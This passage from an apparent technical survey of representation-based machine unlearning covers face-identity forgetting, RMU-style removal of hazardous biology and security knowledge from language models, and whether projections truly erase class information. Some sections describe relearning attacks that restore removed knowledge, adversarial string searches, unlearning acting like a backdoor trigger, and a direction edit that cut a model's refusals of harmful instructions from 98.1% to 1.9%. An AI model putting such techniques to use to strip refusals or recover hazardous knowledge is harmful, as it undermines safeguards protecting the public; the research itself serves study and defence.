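The entropy is computed from the prediction averaged over a batch, so a single image can still get a confident label as long as the batch's predictions spread over many classes. Removing the entropy term left forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.1%, and the score of an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data rose from 58.4 to 63.1. Le and colleagues did not report how clustered the embeddings were without the term, so it is unclear whether the term prevents regrouping.

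### Pushing images apart without a target

Zakharov (2025), in *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, uses no target at all. A face model can group photographs of people it never saw in training, so he tries to break up the group directly. His dispersion loss is the average, over all pairs of images of the same person, of

max(0, m + cos(fᵢ, fⱼ)),

where fᵢ and fⱼ are the two embeddings and m is a margin, set to 0.2. A pair stops contributing to the loss once its cosine falls below −0.2.

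With many images, not every pair can be that far apart. The average pairwise cosine of n unit vectors can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), by the same calculation that gave the simplex arrangement its cosine. The average reaches this limit when the vectors sum to zero. For 15 images the limit is about −0.07, and at most six images can all have pairwise cosines of −0.2 or lower.

The cutoff is still useful. If the loss were the average cosine, two tight groups on opposite sides of the sphere would score as well as an even spread, because the vectors sum to zero in both cases. With the cutoff, a pair on opposite sides has a loss of zero, the same as a pair with a cosine of −0.2, while a pair in the same group has a loss of 1.2. The two groups then have an average loss of about 0.6, compared with 0.2 for images whose embeddings are all perpendicular.

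Zakharov also tests a "hard" version, which pushes each image away only from the most similar image of the same person. This targets the pairs most likely to produce a match.

In the main experiment, the model was trained without a retain loss to forget ten people, each with about 15 training images. The average cosine between images of the same forgotten person fell from 0.615 to 0.089 with the ordinary loss and to 0.086 with the hard loss. Random relabelling also reduced classification accuracy on these people, from 98% to zero, but left the average cosine at 0.615.

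Searching for the forgotten people gave a less favourable result. Zakharov used one photograph as a query and ranked all the others by similarity. Mean average precision, which is high when all of a person's other photographs appear near the top, fell from 88.7% to 17.8%. But in 67% of searches the first result was still the right person. Adding 75,000 photographs of other people to the collection reduced this to 57%. The first result is right whenever one photograph of the same person is closest to the query, even if the rest are far away. Zakharov attributes these remaining matches partly to near-duplicate photographs and partly to how little aligned face images of one person vary.

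### A comparison on the same faces

Öztürk and colleagues tested both of Zakharov's losses against three of their own on WebFace4M, a collection of about 4.2 million photographs of 205,990 people. They trained the original model on 100,000 of these people and chose either 1,000 or 5,000 of the others to forget. They used 80% of each forgotten person's images for unlearning and kept back 20% to test whether the model had forgotten the person or only the photographs used for unlearning.

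Before this split they removed near-duplicates, keeping one image from each occasion. A network can't easily send two almost identical images to distant places. If moving an image by one unit in pixel space can move its embedding by at most L, the angle θ between two embeddings satisfies

cos θ ≥ 1 − (L²/2) · ‖x_a − x_b‖²,

where x_a and x_b are the images. When the images are nearly equal, the cosine has to stay close to 1 unless training makes L very large. Öztürk and colleagues found that such pairs kept producing large gradients and destabilised training. They also see little to gain from separating them, since ordinary tracking software can already link two frames of the same video.

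#### Weak and strong forgetting

The study defines two standards of forgetting. Weak forgetting, the goal described earlier, means that a forgotten person's photographs no longer match. Under strong forgetting, the scores between those photographs have the same distribution as scores between strangers.

The difference matters if someone can see the scores. Suppose the threshold is 0.35 and a forgotten person's photographs score 0.25 with each other. The system reports no match, but photographs of different people rarely score that high, so an observer could use the score to link the photographs unless the forgetting is strong.

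Öztürk and colleagues measure this with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of scores would have to shift to become the other. A distance of zero means that the scores of forgotten people exactly match those of strangers. The distance can be misleading because the strangers' scores also come from the altered model. With CURE, the method without identity labels, the distance was only 0.026, but scores between strangers had shifted by 0.943. The model now gave nearly everyone a similar embedding and had lost most of its ability to find retained people.

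#### The three new losses

Centroid push is a cheaper form of dispersion. It compares each embedding f with the average direction c of that person's embeddings, instead of comparing all the pairs:

average of (1 + f · c).

Training recalculates c as the embeddings move. This loss has no cutoff, and the average of f · c over a person's images equals the length of their average embedding. So two tight groups on opposite sides of the sphere reach the lowest possible loss, just as an even spread does.

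The target frame, the method described in the last section, gives each image its own fixed target. The targets should be perpendicular to each other and to the weight vectors of the 100,000 retained people, but in 512 dimensions at most 512 directions can be mutually perpendicular. Öztürk and colleagues approximate this by choosing targets one at a time. For each target, they generate a set of random candidates and keep the one whose highest cosine with any retained person or earlier target is lowest. A purely random target would be nearly perpendicular to most retained people, but its cosine with the closest of the 100,000 would typically be about 0.19.

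Their third loss, extended CosFace, also separates the images of one person, but its targets move during training. Each forget image gets its own class in the head, with a trainable weight vector, and the CosFace loss pushes all the classes apart.

#### Results on used and unseen photographs

The table shows results for 1,000 forgotten people. "Gap" is the Wasserstein distance between same-person and stranger scores. At the matching threshold, one in 10,000 pairs of strangers is wrongly accepted as a match. The last column gives the share of successful searches for retained people, at a setting where one in 10,000 searches for someone outside the gallery returns a name.

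| Method | Gap, images used in forgetting | Gap, unseen images | Unseen pairs that still match | Retained people identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.480 | 0.480 | 91.2% | 90.2% |
| Pairwise dispersion | 0.162 | 0.153 | 21.6% | 94.6% |
| Hard dispersion | 0.100 | 0.103 | 12.8% | 93.3% |
| Centroid push | 0.435 | 0.370 | 48.5% | 0.0% |
| Extended CosFace | 0.058 | 0.155 | 23.2% | 95.1% |
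| Target frame | 0.006 | 0.110 | 10.6% | 69.4% |

On the images used in forgetting, the target frame comes very close to strong forgetting, with the gap falling from 0.480 to 0.006 and no pair matching at the strict threshold. It also works well when only one of the two photographs in a pair was used, with a gap of about 0.02. This case occurs when a database already held someone's picture before the unlearning and a new one arrives later.

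The gap is 0.110 when both photographs are unseen, slightly larger than with hard dispersion. The match rates are also close. The frame does better at the strict threshold (10.6% against 12.8%) and worse at a threshold that accepts one in 100 pairs of strangers (38.0% against 33.0%). So using thousands of carefully placed targets works about as well as using none on new photographs of the same people.

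This is probably because the targets are unrelated to what the photographs show. The network has to learn an arbitrary position for each training image, and a new photograph has no assigned position. Dispersion is less exact, but it works almost equally well on training images and unseen ones.

#### Averaging brings people back

Face-recognition systems often average the embeddings of several photographs of a person into one template. Öztürk and colleagues did this with the forgotten people's used images and compared the templates with unseen photographs. The match threshold was one that 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers exceeds. With extended CosFace, the share of comparisons above the threshold rose from 12% with single images to 95% with templates. With the target frame, it rose from 1% to 27%.

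Separate targets make averaging especially effective. Suppose a person has n used images with perpendicular, unit-length embeddings, and a new photograph has a small cosine e with each of them. The template points in the direction of the sum of the n embeddings, which has length √n, so its cosine with the new photograph is n·e/√n = √n·e. If e = 0.08, each single comparison looks like one between strangers, but with 25 images the cosine with the template is 0.4. Averaging would fail only if the leftover similarity were zero on average.

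The attack requires knowing which old images belong to the same person. The altered model no longer provides that information, but a database from before the unlearning would contain it. Öztürk and colleagues conclude that the operator also has to delete the old templates.

#### Different forgotten people match each other

Centroid push performed worst of the five losses. Same-person scores hardly moved toward those of strangers, and different forgotten people began to match. At the threshold meant to accept 0.01% of stranger pairs, the model accepted 26.5% of pairs showing two different forgotten people for images used in the unlearning, and 10.6% for unseen images. The rate was 3.6% with pairwise dispersion and 1.2% with hard dispersion, and it rounded to zero with separate targets.

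The centroid and dispersion losses do not keep different forgotten people apart. Each loss depends only on images of the same person, so the embeddings of many people can collect in the same regions. The target frame prevents this by also placing different people's targets apart.

This grouping also made the system worse at identifying people who were not being forgotten. The forgotten people were still in the gallery, and photographs of strangers scored high against their scattered embeddings. To keep false identifications at one in 10,000, the system needed a threshold so high that it no longer identified any retained person. The effect depended on how many people were forgotten, for no obvious reason. With 5,000 forgotten people, the matches between them almost disappeared at the strict threshold, and the system identified 81.7% of retained people.

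#### The cost to everyone else

The target frame reduced identification of retained people from 90.2% to 69.4%. Each retained person's photographs became less consistent with one another, and more of their scores fell below the threshold, which the targets had not raised. With 5,000 people to forget, identification dropped to 44.7%. Hard dispersion kept it at 91.2%, while pairwise dispersion reduced it to 18.5%.

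Unlearning also made the model worse at identifying people who were neither in the training data nor on the forget list. Öztürk and colleagues tested 1,000 such people, and the original model identified 74.4% of their photographs. Every method lowered this figure, including those that improved results for retained people. It fell to 68.3% with extended CosFace, 64.9% with hard dispersion and 55.3% with the frame. The retain loss probably protects retained people better than anyone else because it keeps training the model on them.

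The changes can also reveal that unlearning took place, because someone who knows the original model's score distribution can compare it with the altered model's, even without knowing who was forgotten. Öztürk and colleagues define the footprint as the sum of the shifts in the retained people's same-person and stranger scores. It was 0.015 for hard dispersion and 0.10 for the frame, rising to 0.24 when the frame was used to forget 5,000 people.

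They therefore recommend hard dispersion when forgotten people only need to fall below the matching threshold, and the target frame when their scores have to look like those of strangers. However, how much the frame harms identification of everyone else depends on the network. The results above are for iResNet-34, a convolutional network. On ViT-B, a larger transformer, the frame still prevented every match between used images at the strict threshold. Identification of retained people fell from 100% to 98.2% with the frame and to 87.5% with hard dispersion. For people outside both groups, it fell from 70.2% to 69.9% with the frame and to 59.7% with hard dispersion.

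## How does the same method work in language models?

Developers may want to remove a language model's knowledge of a subject such as virology, for example because it could help someone build a weapon, but the model has no output class for that subject. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method for removing such knowledge, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Like the methods for images and faces, RMU trains a network until its internal vectors for the unwanted material reach a chosen target.

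A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a vector called an activation. Most of the experiments below use Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023 with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. RMU puts its target at an early layer rather than right before the head, and it moves the activation of every token in a forget text.

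### Marking off a subject

No label defines the class, so the forget set is a collection of texts. For biology, Li and colleagues used the research papers that experts had used to write questions about hazardous knowledge. For computer security, they searched the code-hosting site GitHub by keyword and kept the passages that another language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for detailed content on attacks.

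The retain set is text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better without them, because preserving the model's response to such similar material could bring back what it was meant to forget. The harmless texts share a lot of vocabulary with the texts to be forgotten. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a word overlap of 20.8% for biology and 27.5% for security.

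These studies measure success with multiple-choice questions. The WMDP benchmark has 3,668 of them on hazardous biology, computer security and chemistry, each with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry, because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability. Training never uses the questions, so they test whether forgetting spreads from a sample of texts to the whole subject. A second benchmark, MMLU, tests general knowledge in 57 subjects. The aim is to remove an ability, and most of these studies don't compare the result with a retrained model.

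### Training toward a fixed vector

RMU uses the squared-distance loss described earlier, once for each set of texts:

L = average over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · average over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the activation of token t at the chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the original model's activation for the same token. The target is a random unit vector u multiplied by a constant c. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues chose layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200, and updated weights only in layers 5 to 7.

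The entries of the direction vector u are random numbers between 0 and 1, rescaled to give the vector length one. The product of two such independent numbers averages 1/4 and the square of one averages 1/3, so two vectors drawn this way have a cosine of about 0.75. They are therefore much more alike than truly random directions, whose cosine is near zero. The choice of direction seems to matter little. An earlier version of the method steered activations toward those of a novice in the subject, and Li and colleagues found that it succeeded because it made the activations longer.

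RMU reduced Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the security questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the losses were concentrated in related subjects. Virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is no better than guessing, and computer security fell from 65% to 45%. The model had lost introductory material that its developers would want to keep.

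Chen and colleagues tried to make the target more selective by scaling each of its coordinates according to how active that coordinate is on forget texts compared with retain texts. In their tests on Zephyr, the gain over RMU was small. Their method scored 28.5% on biology against RMU's 28.8%, 25.8% on security against 28.0%, and 57.1% on MMLU against 56.9%.

### Why length and layer matter

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains how a fixed target disrupts the model's answers. If every forget token's activation is the target c·u plus a small error, the later layers receive almost the same input whatever the question. Their output then varies around one fixed set of scores. As this predicts, the model became less confident, and the top scores of the tokens it generated were lower than in the original model.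 Its answers are often nonsense.

Length probably helps because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so later layers can't easily turn a long activation back toward anything useful. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a vector of length 2 by 27 degrees, but one of length 6.5 by only 9 degrees.

A target length that works at one layer can fail at another. Dang and colleagues kept the target length c at 6.5 and tried every layer of Zephyr from the 3rd to the 31st. RMU worked up to layer 10 and failed from layer 11 on. In the early layers, activations on forget texts started shorter than 6.5 and grew to that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, and training didn't change their length.

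The loss still pulls on those longer activations, so something else must keep them from moving. It may be the retain loss, since changing every activation by, say, 1% increases that loss more when the activations are longer. If so, the relevant quantity is the distance to the target divided by the activation's own length. For an activation perpendicular to the target, this ratio is 3.4 at length 2 and 1.2 at length 10.

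Adaptive RMU, which Dang and colleagues propose, makes the target's length depend on the text:

target = β · ‖h₀‖ · u

With β = 5, the target is always five times as long as the original activation, and the ratio above is 5.1 at every layer. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, the adaptive version reduced accuracy on the biology questions by 15.6 points more than RMU did. At layer 7, where RMU already works, biology accuracy was 23.7% with the adaptive version and 28.8% with RMU, but MMLU accuracy was also lower, at 55.0% compared with 56.8%.

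#### Dropping length from the loss

A loss that ignores length should fail if forgetting depends only on length. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, replaced both squared distances with cosine losses, which ignore length, so the c in their formula cancels out. They also let training adjust the retain weight α because the best value varied widely between models.

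Each method's score is its forgetting multiplied by its remaining MMLU accuracy, with both corrected for guessing. The score is 1 if forgetting and general knowledge are both perfect, and 0 if general knowledge has fallen to chance.

| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
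| Llama3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

So direction alone can be enough, at least on some models. The experiment doesn't separate the cosine loss's contribution to the gain from that of the adjustable weight. The methods are also fragile, since RMU hardly improved on the untouched model in three of the four cases and the cosine version destroyed Llama's general knowledge.

Atil and colleagues also tried an RMU-like loss on toxic language, which is a style rather than a subject, but it reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. The direction that separates toxic from harmless text changes from layer to layer, so they trained the activations at each of nine layers to be perpendicular to that layer's toxicity direction. This reduced toxicity by 6–24%.

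### Harmless questions that mention the forgotten subject

A single word from the forget texts can disrupt an RMU model's answer to an unrelated question. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set, leaving the correct answer unchanged. After RMU, accuracy was 19.0% lower than the original model's, and after adaptive RMU it was 30.2% lower. The average drop was 43.3% for methods that instead train the model to give forget texts a low probability.

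Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training. Unlearning teaches the model to produce the target activation when words from the forget texts appear, even in a harmless question. A longer target strengthens forgetting but also damages more answers to ordinary questions. To reduce the damage, they add a little random noise to the activations that the retain loss is meant to preserve. This recovered 34.2% of the lost accuracy for RMU and 81.7% for adaptive RMU.

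#### Targets from nearby text

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, change the target instead. Ordinary text never produces an activation like RMU's random vector, so the later layers have not learned to process one. *RA²* moves forget activations to places that ordinary text does occupy:

1. Run the retain texts through the model and collect their activations at one layer (layer 7 in Zephyr).
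2. Pick 5,000 possible targets from these, each time adding the activation farthest from those already chosen, so that they cover the whole range.
3. For each forget token, find the three targets with the highest cosine similarity to its activation, and train the activation toward them, giving the closest the most weight.
4. Keep the retain texts' activations at the next layer close to their original values.

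The targets therefore differ from token to token. They also shift slowly during training to follow the retain texts.

Ling and colleagues tested harmless questions in a risky context by putting a WMDP example before each MMLU question and scoring only the MMLU answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
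| | RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| | *RA²* | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 76.2 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| | RMU | 36.3 | 57.3 | 44.5 |
| | *RA²* | 31.0 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

On Zephyr, the two methods are almost tied in the first two columns and differ by 13 points in the last. In one example, the model was asked which pigment makes plants green. After RMU, it answered correctly without a preface but wrote "This is a saaaa" when a preface mentioned biosecurity. After *RA²*, it still answered chlorophyll with the same preface.

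The direction of movement causes much of the difference. When Ling and colleagues reversed the sign of the forget loss on Zephyr, pushing activations away from the nearby targets, scores on the two usual benchmarks, biology and MMLU, hardly changed, but accuracy after a WMDP example fell from 43% to 24%.

### Targets that carry a meaning

Since RMU works with an arbitrary direction, a developer could also choose one that represents a concept. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond forgetting* with concepts such as truthfulness. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the activations of true answers from those of untrue ones and used its weight vector, scaled to length one, as the direction v. The target for each forget text is its original activation plus c·v.

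The chosen direction produced about as much forgetting as a random one. On Zephyr, average accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, compared with 25.6% for the random direction. The chosen direction also raised accuracy on the single-answer version of TruthfulQA from 39.0% to 44.9%, compared with 38.4% for the random direction. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

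Other concepts had larger effects:

- With a direction for refusal, Llama-3-8B refused 100% of harmless instructions, up from 3.8%.
- With a direction for the task of naming a country's capital, Zephyr's accuracy rose from 24.6% to 69.0% on prompts that gave only the country and didn't state the task.
- With a direction for worked examples, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 10.1% to 47.2%. But forgetting was weak (from 64.4% to 41.6%), and MMLU fell from 71.8% to 58.7%.

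None of these test questions belong to the forgotten subjects. Training on biology and security texts moved the model's activations on other prompts too, despite the retain loss, probably because the retain set contains only Wikipedia text, which is unlike a question or an instruction. A random direction may spread in the same way without anyone noticing, because it doesn't correspond to any behaviour that a benchmark measures. Dang and colleagues point out that this spread is also a risk. When they trained Llama-3-8B to remove the refusal direction from its activations on forget texts, its refusals of harmful instructions fell from 98.1% to 1.9%.

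The direction has to stay fixed throughout training. If each step draws a new random direction u with an average of zero, the expected loss is

E‖h − (h₀ + c·u)‖² = ‖h − h₀‖² + c²,

which is lowest when the activation doesn't move at all. In an experiment on Zephyr, redrawing the direction left accuracy on the hazardous questions at 53.1%, and the activations kept a cosine of 0.98 with the originals. With a fixed direction, the figures were 26.5% and 0.11.

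### Removed or hidden?

RMU leaves 29 of Zephyr's 32 layers unchanged, so any knowledge stored in those layers' weights is still there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

They also present two results that suggest the opposite. First, they trained linear probes on half of the hazardous questions to pick the right option from the model's activations. On the other half, the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. Second, they ran an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model answer a question it would otherwise refuse. The search succeeded in under 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, a larger model, but the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

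Neither result shows that the knowledge is gone. A probe reads activations, and if these are close to one fixed vector, they contain no information about what the weights could produce from a normal input. Dang, Pham and colleagues give a similar explanation for the failed search. The search estimates how changing each token would affect the output. When the activations stay near c·u whatever the prompt, these estimates are close to zero and don't help the search choose which tokens to change.

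Ling and colleagues got more direct evidence from a test on memorised book passages. They measured how well an outsider can tell from a model's predictions that a passage was in its training data, on a scale where a model retrained without the books scores about zero. The original model scored −57.5, compared with −58.0 after *RA²* and −61.9 after RMU, so by this measure neither method brought the model closer to the retrained one.

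#### What further training brings back

Relearning tests, which a later section describes for image classifiers, are used to check whether knowledge remains in the weights. Li and colleagues found that training a model further on the security texts after RMU restored its performance on the security questions, so RMU offers little protection once anyone can download and retrain the model.

That result alone doesn't show whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned it again from the texts. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They divide the forget material into two parts that share as little information as possible, unlearn both, retrain the model on one part and test it on the other. Any answers that return must come mostly from what the model still knew.

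On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU reduced accuracy on the security questions from 57.6% to 28.7%. Retraining on the other part brought it back to 54.6%, recovering 90% of the loss, so most of the security knowledge was evidently still in the model. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.0% to 26.7%, and retraining brought it back to 49.8%, recovering 62% of the loss.

To see why the forgotten knowledge returns so easily, Xiao and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the original model's activations on the forget texts. This method finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A few main directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mostly changed the activations along the main directions. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change,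 but much less of the change along minor directions.

Their theory treats the network as approximately linear in its weights. The share of a change that T steps of retraining reverse is then about

1 − exp(−k·σ²·T),

where σ² is the variance along the direction and k is a constant. Suppose retraining has reversed 90% of the change along a direction with variance 1. Along a direction with variance 0.01, it has reversed only about 2%.

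This suggests unlearning along the minor directions, so Xiao and colleagues remove the main directions from each activation before computing the forget loss. With RMU, this change hardly helped, lowering accuracy on the security questions after retraining from 54.6% to 53.9%. It helped more when combined with an existing technique that filters the main directions out of the weight updates, lowering accuracy after retraining from 50.5% to 43.3%. The lowest accuracy, 31.6%, came from applying both changes to a method that has no target and only pushes activations perpendicular to their original values.

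## Does moving a class to one point remove the information about it?

Moving a class to one point usually does not remove the information about it. It changes where the class's embeddings lie, but the information is gone only if no classifier can tell those embeddings from the embeddings of other images.

### Moving and merging

The mutual information between an embedding z and a label is how much seeing the embedding reduces uncertainty about the label, on average. It is zero only when the two are statistically independent. A vector z′ calculated from z alone can't contain more information about the label than z does. This rule is called the data processing inequality. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), a paper on erasing concepts from embeddings, uses it to argue that a model's output can't reveal more about a concept than its hidden layers contain.

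The same rule shows that a reversible change, one that lets someone calculate z from z′, loses no information. Rotating all the embeddings, shifting them and multiplying them by 0.001 are all reversible. These changes don't even stop a linear probe. If z′ = Az for an invertible matrix A, a probe with weights w on z gives the same scores as a probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw on z′. A reversible nonlinear change can defeat a linear probe, but a flexible enough classifier still succeeds.

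Merging classes loses the information that distinguishes them from one another. Suppose ten equally common classes form ten separate clusters, so that an embedding reveals its label exactly and carries log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits about it. If unlearning sends three of the classes to one point, an embedding there could come from any of the three, and a guess is right one time in three. The loss is 0.3 × log₂ 3, or 0.48 bits. Embeddings keep the other 2.85 bits because they still identify each of the seven retained classes, and any embedding at the shared point must come from a forgotten class. If only one class is forgotten and it has its own target, no information is lost, because checking whether an embedding lies at the target identifies the class perfectly.

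Training can even make the forget group easier to identify. Suppose forget and retain images differ along one coordinate, where both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 2 apart. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier is wrong 16% of the time. If training reduces the forget group's standard deviation to 0.1 without moving its mean, the error falls to 1.8%. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the network computes the new embedding from the image, not from the old embedding. Lowering the losses also tends to separate the groups. The forget loss is low only if forget images reach the target, and the retain loss usually keeps other images away from it, so an encoder that lowers both has learned to detect the forget class.

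Removing a class completely requires its embeddings to overlap with those of other images. If cat embeddings had exactly the same distribution as dog embeddings, no classifier could separate the two.

In *Representation Unlearning*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) aim for such an overlap. They leave the encoder unchanged and train a small map after it. Their forget loss is the average squared distance between each mapped forget embedding and embeddings drawn from the whole dataset. They expect this loss to make the forget images "indistinguishable from the general population". But this average equals the squared distance from the forget embedding to the mean of the dataset's embeddings, plus a constant, so the loss is lowest when every forget embedding is exactly at that mean. After neural collapse, no other class is at the mean, because the classes form a simplex around it.

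The method's formal condition for forgetting is zero mutual information between the new embedding and the forget image. Giving every forget image the same embedding meets this condition, because no one can tell from the embedding which forget image produced it. But the embedding can still show that the image was a forget image.

The map is linear when retain data are available. When the class means form a simplex, a reversible linear map with a constant term can move one mean to the centre and leave the others in place. The forget accuracy of 1.9% that Almudévar and Ortega report on CIFAR-10, with 93.5% accuracy on the other classes, is therefore possible without any loss of information.

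### Deleting a direction

POUR, the method of Le and colleagues, deletes a direction from the embeddings instead of pulling them to a target. If w is the head's weight vector for the forgotten class, each embedding z becomes

z′ = z − (w·z / ‖w‖²) · w.

This is an orthogonal projection, which removes only the part of z along w. It isn't reversible and needs no training. For a model without a head, the average embedding of the forgotten class can replace w.

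The theory behind the method assumes neural collapse. The class means v₁, …, v_C then have length one, every pair has cosine −1/(C − 1), and w points along the forgotten class's mean, v_f. The projection sends v_f to the origin. Every other mean has a component of −1/(C − 1) along v_f, and removing it gives

u_i = v_i + v_f/(C − 1).

Multiplying out, with the known cosines, gives

‖u_i‖² = 1 − 1/(C − 1)² = C(C − 2)/(C − 1)²

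u_i · u_j = −C/(C − 1)².

The remaining means all have the same length. Dividing the second line by the first gives the cosine between any two of them, −1/(C − 2), which is the simplex value for C − 1 classes. The retained classes are therefore again as far apart in angle as possible.

Le and colleagues offer two versions. POUR-P inserts the projection between the encoder and the head. The encoder doesn't change, so anyone who holds the model can take the projection out again. POUR-D changes the encoder by distillation, which means training one model to copy another's outputs. It trains a copy of the encoder to produce the projected embeddings itself, with the loss

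‖new embedding − projected old embedding‖²,

averaged over the forget images. Each forget image therefore has its own target, although under complete collapse all of these targets are at the origin, where one-point contraction also aims.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, POUR-P reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 95.0% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes rose slightly, from 94.5% to 95.0%. With POUR-D, accuracy was 0.4% on the forgotten class and 92.9% on the others. On CIFAR-100, POUR-D reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 1%, while accuracy on the others fell from 77.7% to 73.4%. POUR-D worked less well on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, where accuracy on the forgotten class was still 7.9% and accuracy on the others fell from 87.5% to 81.1%.

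### An example with four classes

Four classes are enough to see what the projection leaves behind. The following example is a new derivation from the formulas above, not a result from the POUR paper. The four class means form a tetrahedron:

| Class | Mean before projection | Mean after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| A | (0.943, 0, −0.333) | (0.943, 0, 0) |
| B | (−0.471, 0.816, −0.333) | (−0.471, 0.816, 0) |
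| C | (−0.471, −0.816, −0.333) | (−0.471, −0.816, 0) |

The three retained means now each have length 0.943, and the cosine between any two is −1/2, so they form an equilateral triangle with the forgotten mean at its centre.

The original head has the four "before" vectors as its weights and, in this example, no bias terms. At the origin, every class scores zero and gets a probability of 1/4. For every other projected embedding, the forgotten class still scores zero, while the scores of A, B and C add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or higher. The forgotten class therefore never has the highest score except in a tie. Apart from ties, forget accuracy is zero whatever information about the class the embeddings still contain.

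A new linear head can label all four means correctly. In one such head, A, B and C have weight vectors of length one along their projected means and no bias, while the forgotten class has zero weights and a bias of 0.5. At A's mean, A scores 0.943, the forgotten class 0.5, and B and C −0.471 each. By symmetry, B and C score highest at their own means. At the origin, where the forgotten class's mean lies, that class scores 0.5 and the others score zero. Real embeddings are less regular than this example, but on CIFAR-10 a linear probe trained by Yong and colleagues still recovered the forgotten class 83% of the time after POUR-P.

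The projection reduces the distance between the forgotten class and each other class from 1.63 to 0.94, so noisy clusters would overlap more than before.

#### What the projection hides

POUR hides the class from linear classifiers. *LEACE* proves that linear predictors can predict a label no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean embedding. Equal means are enough because a linear score averaged over a class equals the score at the class's mean, so every class has the same average score. The theorem covers all convex losses, including cross-entropy.

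If the label has only two values, forgotten and retained, the projected tetrahedron meets this condition. The three retained means average to the origin, which is also the forgotten mean. No linear score can be positive at the origin and negative at A, B and C, because its value at the origin is the average of its values at those three points.

The four-way head succeeds because it picks the highest of four scores, which isn't a linear operation. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) had already shown this for concepts such as gender in text embeddings. In its example, the data form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. No linear classifier can predict the two-valued concept, but a four-way linear classifier can identify the quadrant, which reveals the concept. The paper proves that this works for any data divided into regions in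 this way, with almost no information lost.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even when groups have equal means, a nonlinear classifier may still recover the label, and a single linear score may still rank the groups better than chance. Both points apply here. The first coordinate is 0 for the forgotten class, 0.943 for A and −0.471 for B and C, so a forgotten image ranks above a randomly chosen retained one two times out of three. A probe's failure to separate forgotten from retained images is therefore weak evidence that the class is gone.

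Extending this protection to all the labels would destroy the classifier. *LEACE* also proves that a linear map gives this protection only if it removes every direction in which the class means differ. A simplex of C classes has C − 1 such directions, and the retained classes need C − 2 of them.

### What "provably optimal" covers

POUR stands for "provably optimal unlearning of representations". The proof assumes the conditions for neural collapse given earlier and a large network trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. It also assumes that each class forms a round Gaussian cloud of the same size.

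Under these assumptions, the theorem shows that assigning each image to the class with the nearest projected mean makes the fewest possible errors on the retained classes. It also shows that as the clouds shrink to points, the model's predictions for forgotten images approach equal probabilities for all retained classes, which Le and colleagues call complete forgetting.

But the new head from the example becomes perfect in the same limit. If the clouds have a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction, assigning each embedding to the nearest of the four means misclassifies about 3% of forgotten images. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it misclassifies fewer than one in 100,000. So the class is easier to find again when the assumptions hold more closely.

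Le and colleagues also argue that the projected embeddings are as close as possible to those of a retrained model. They bound the mismatch between the two models by a sum in which the mismatch on the forgotten class has its own weight. The main paper defines this weight as the share of images that the model assigns to the class, which is zero after unlearning, so the term disappears. The supplement's proof defines it as the share of images that belong to the class, which unlearning doesn't change. With that definition the term remains, and the theorem doesn't establish how large it is.

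The reported measurements suggest that the forgotten class's embeddings still differ greatly from a retrained model's after unlearning with POUR-D. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores how similar two models' embeddings of the same images are, from 0 to 1. On the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, the original model scored 0.26 against a retrained model, and POUR-D raised this only to 0.31. Simply continuing to train on the retain set gave 0.63.

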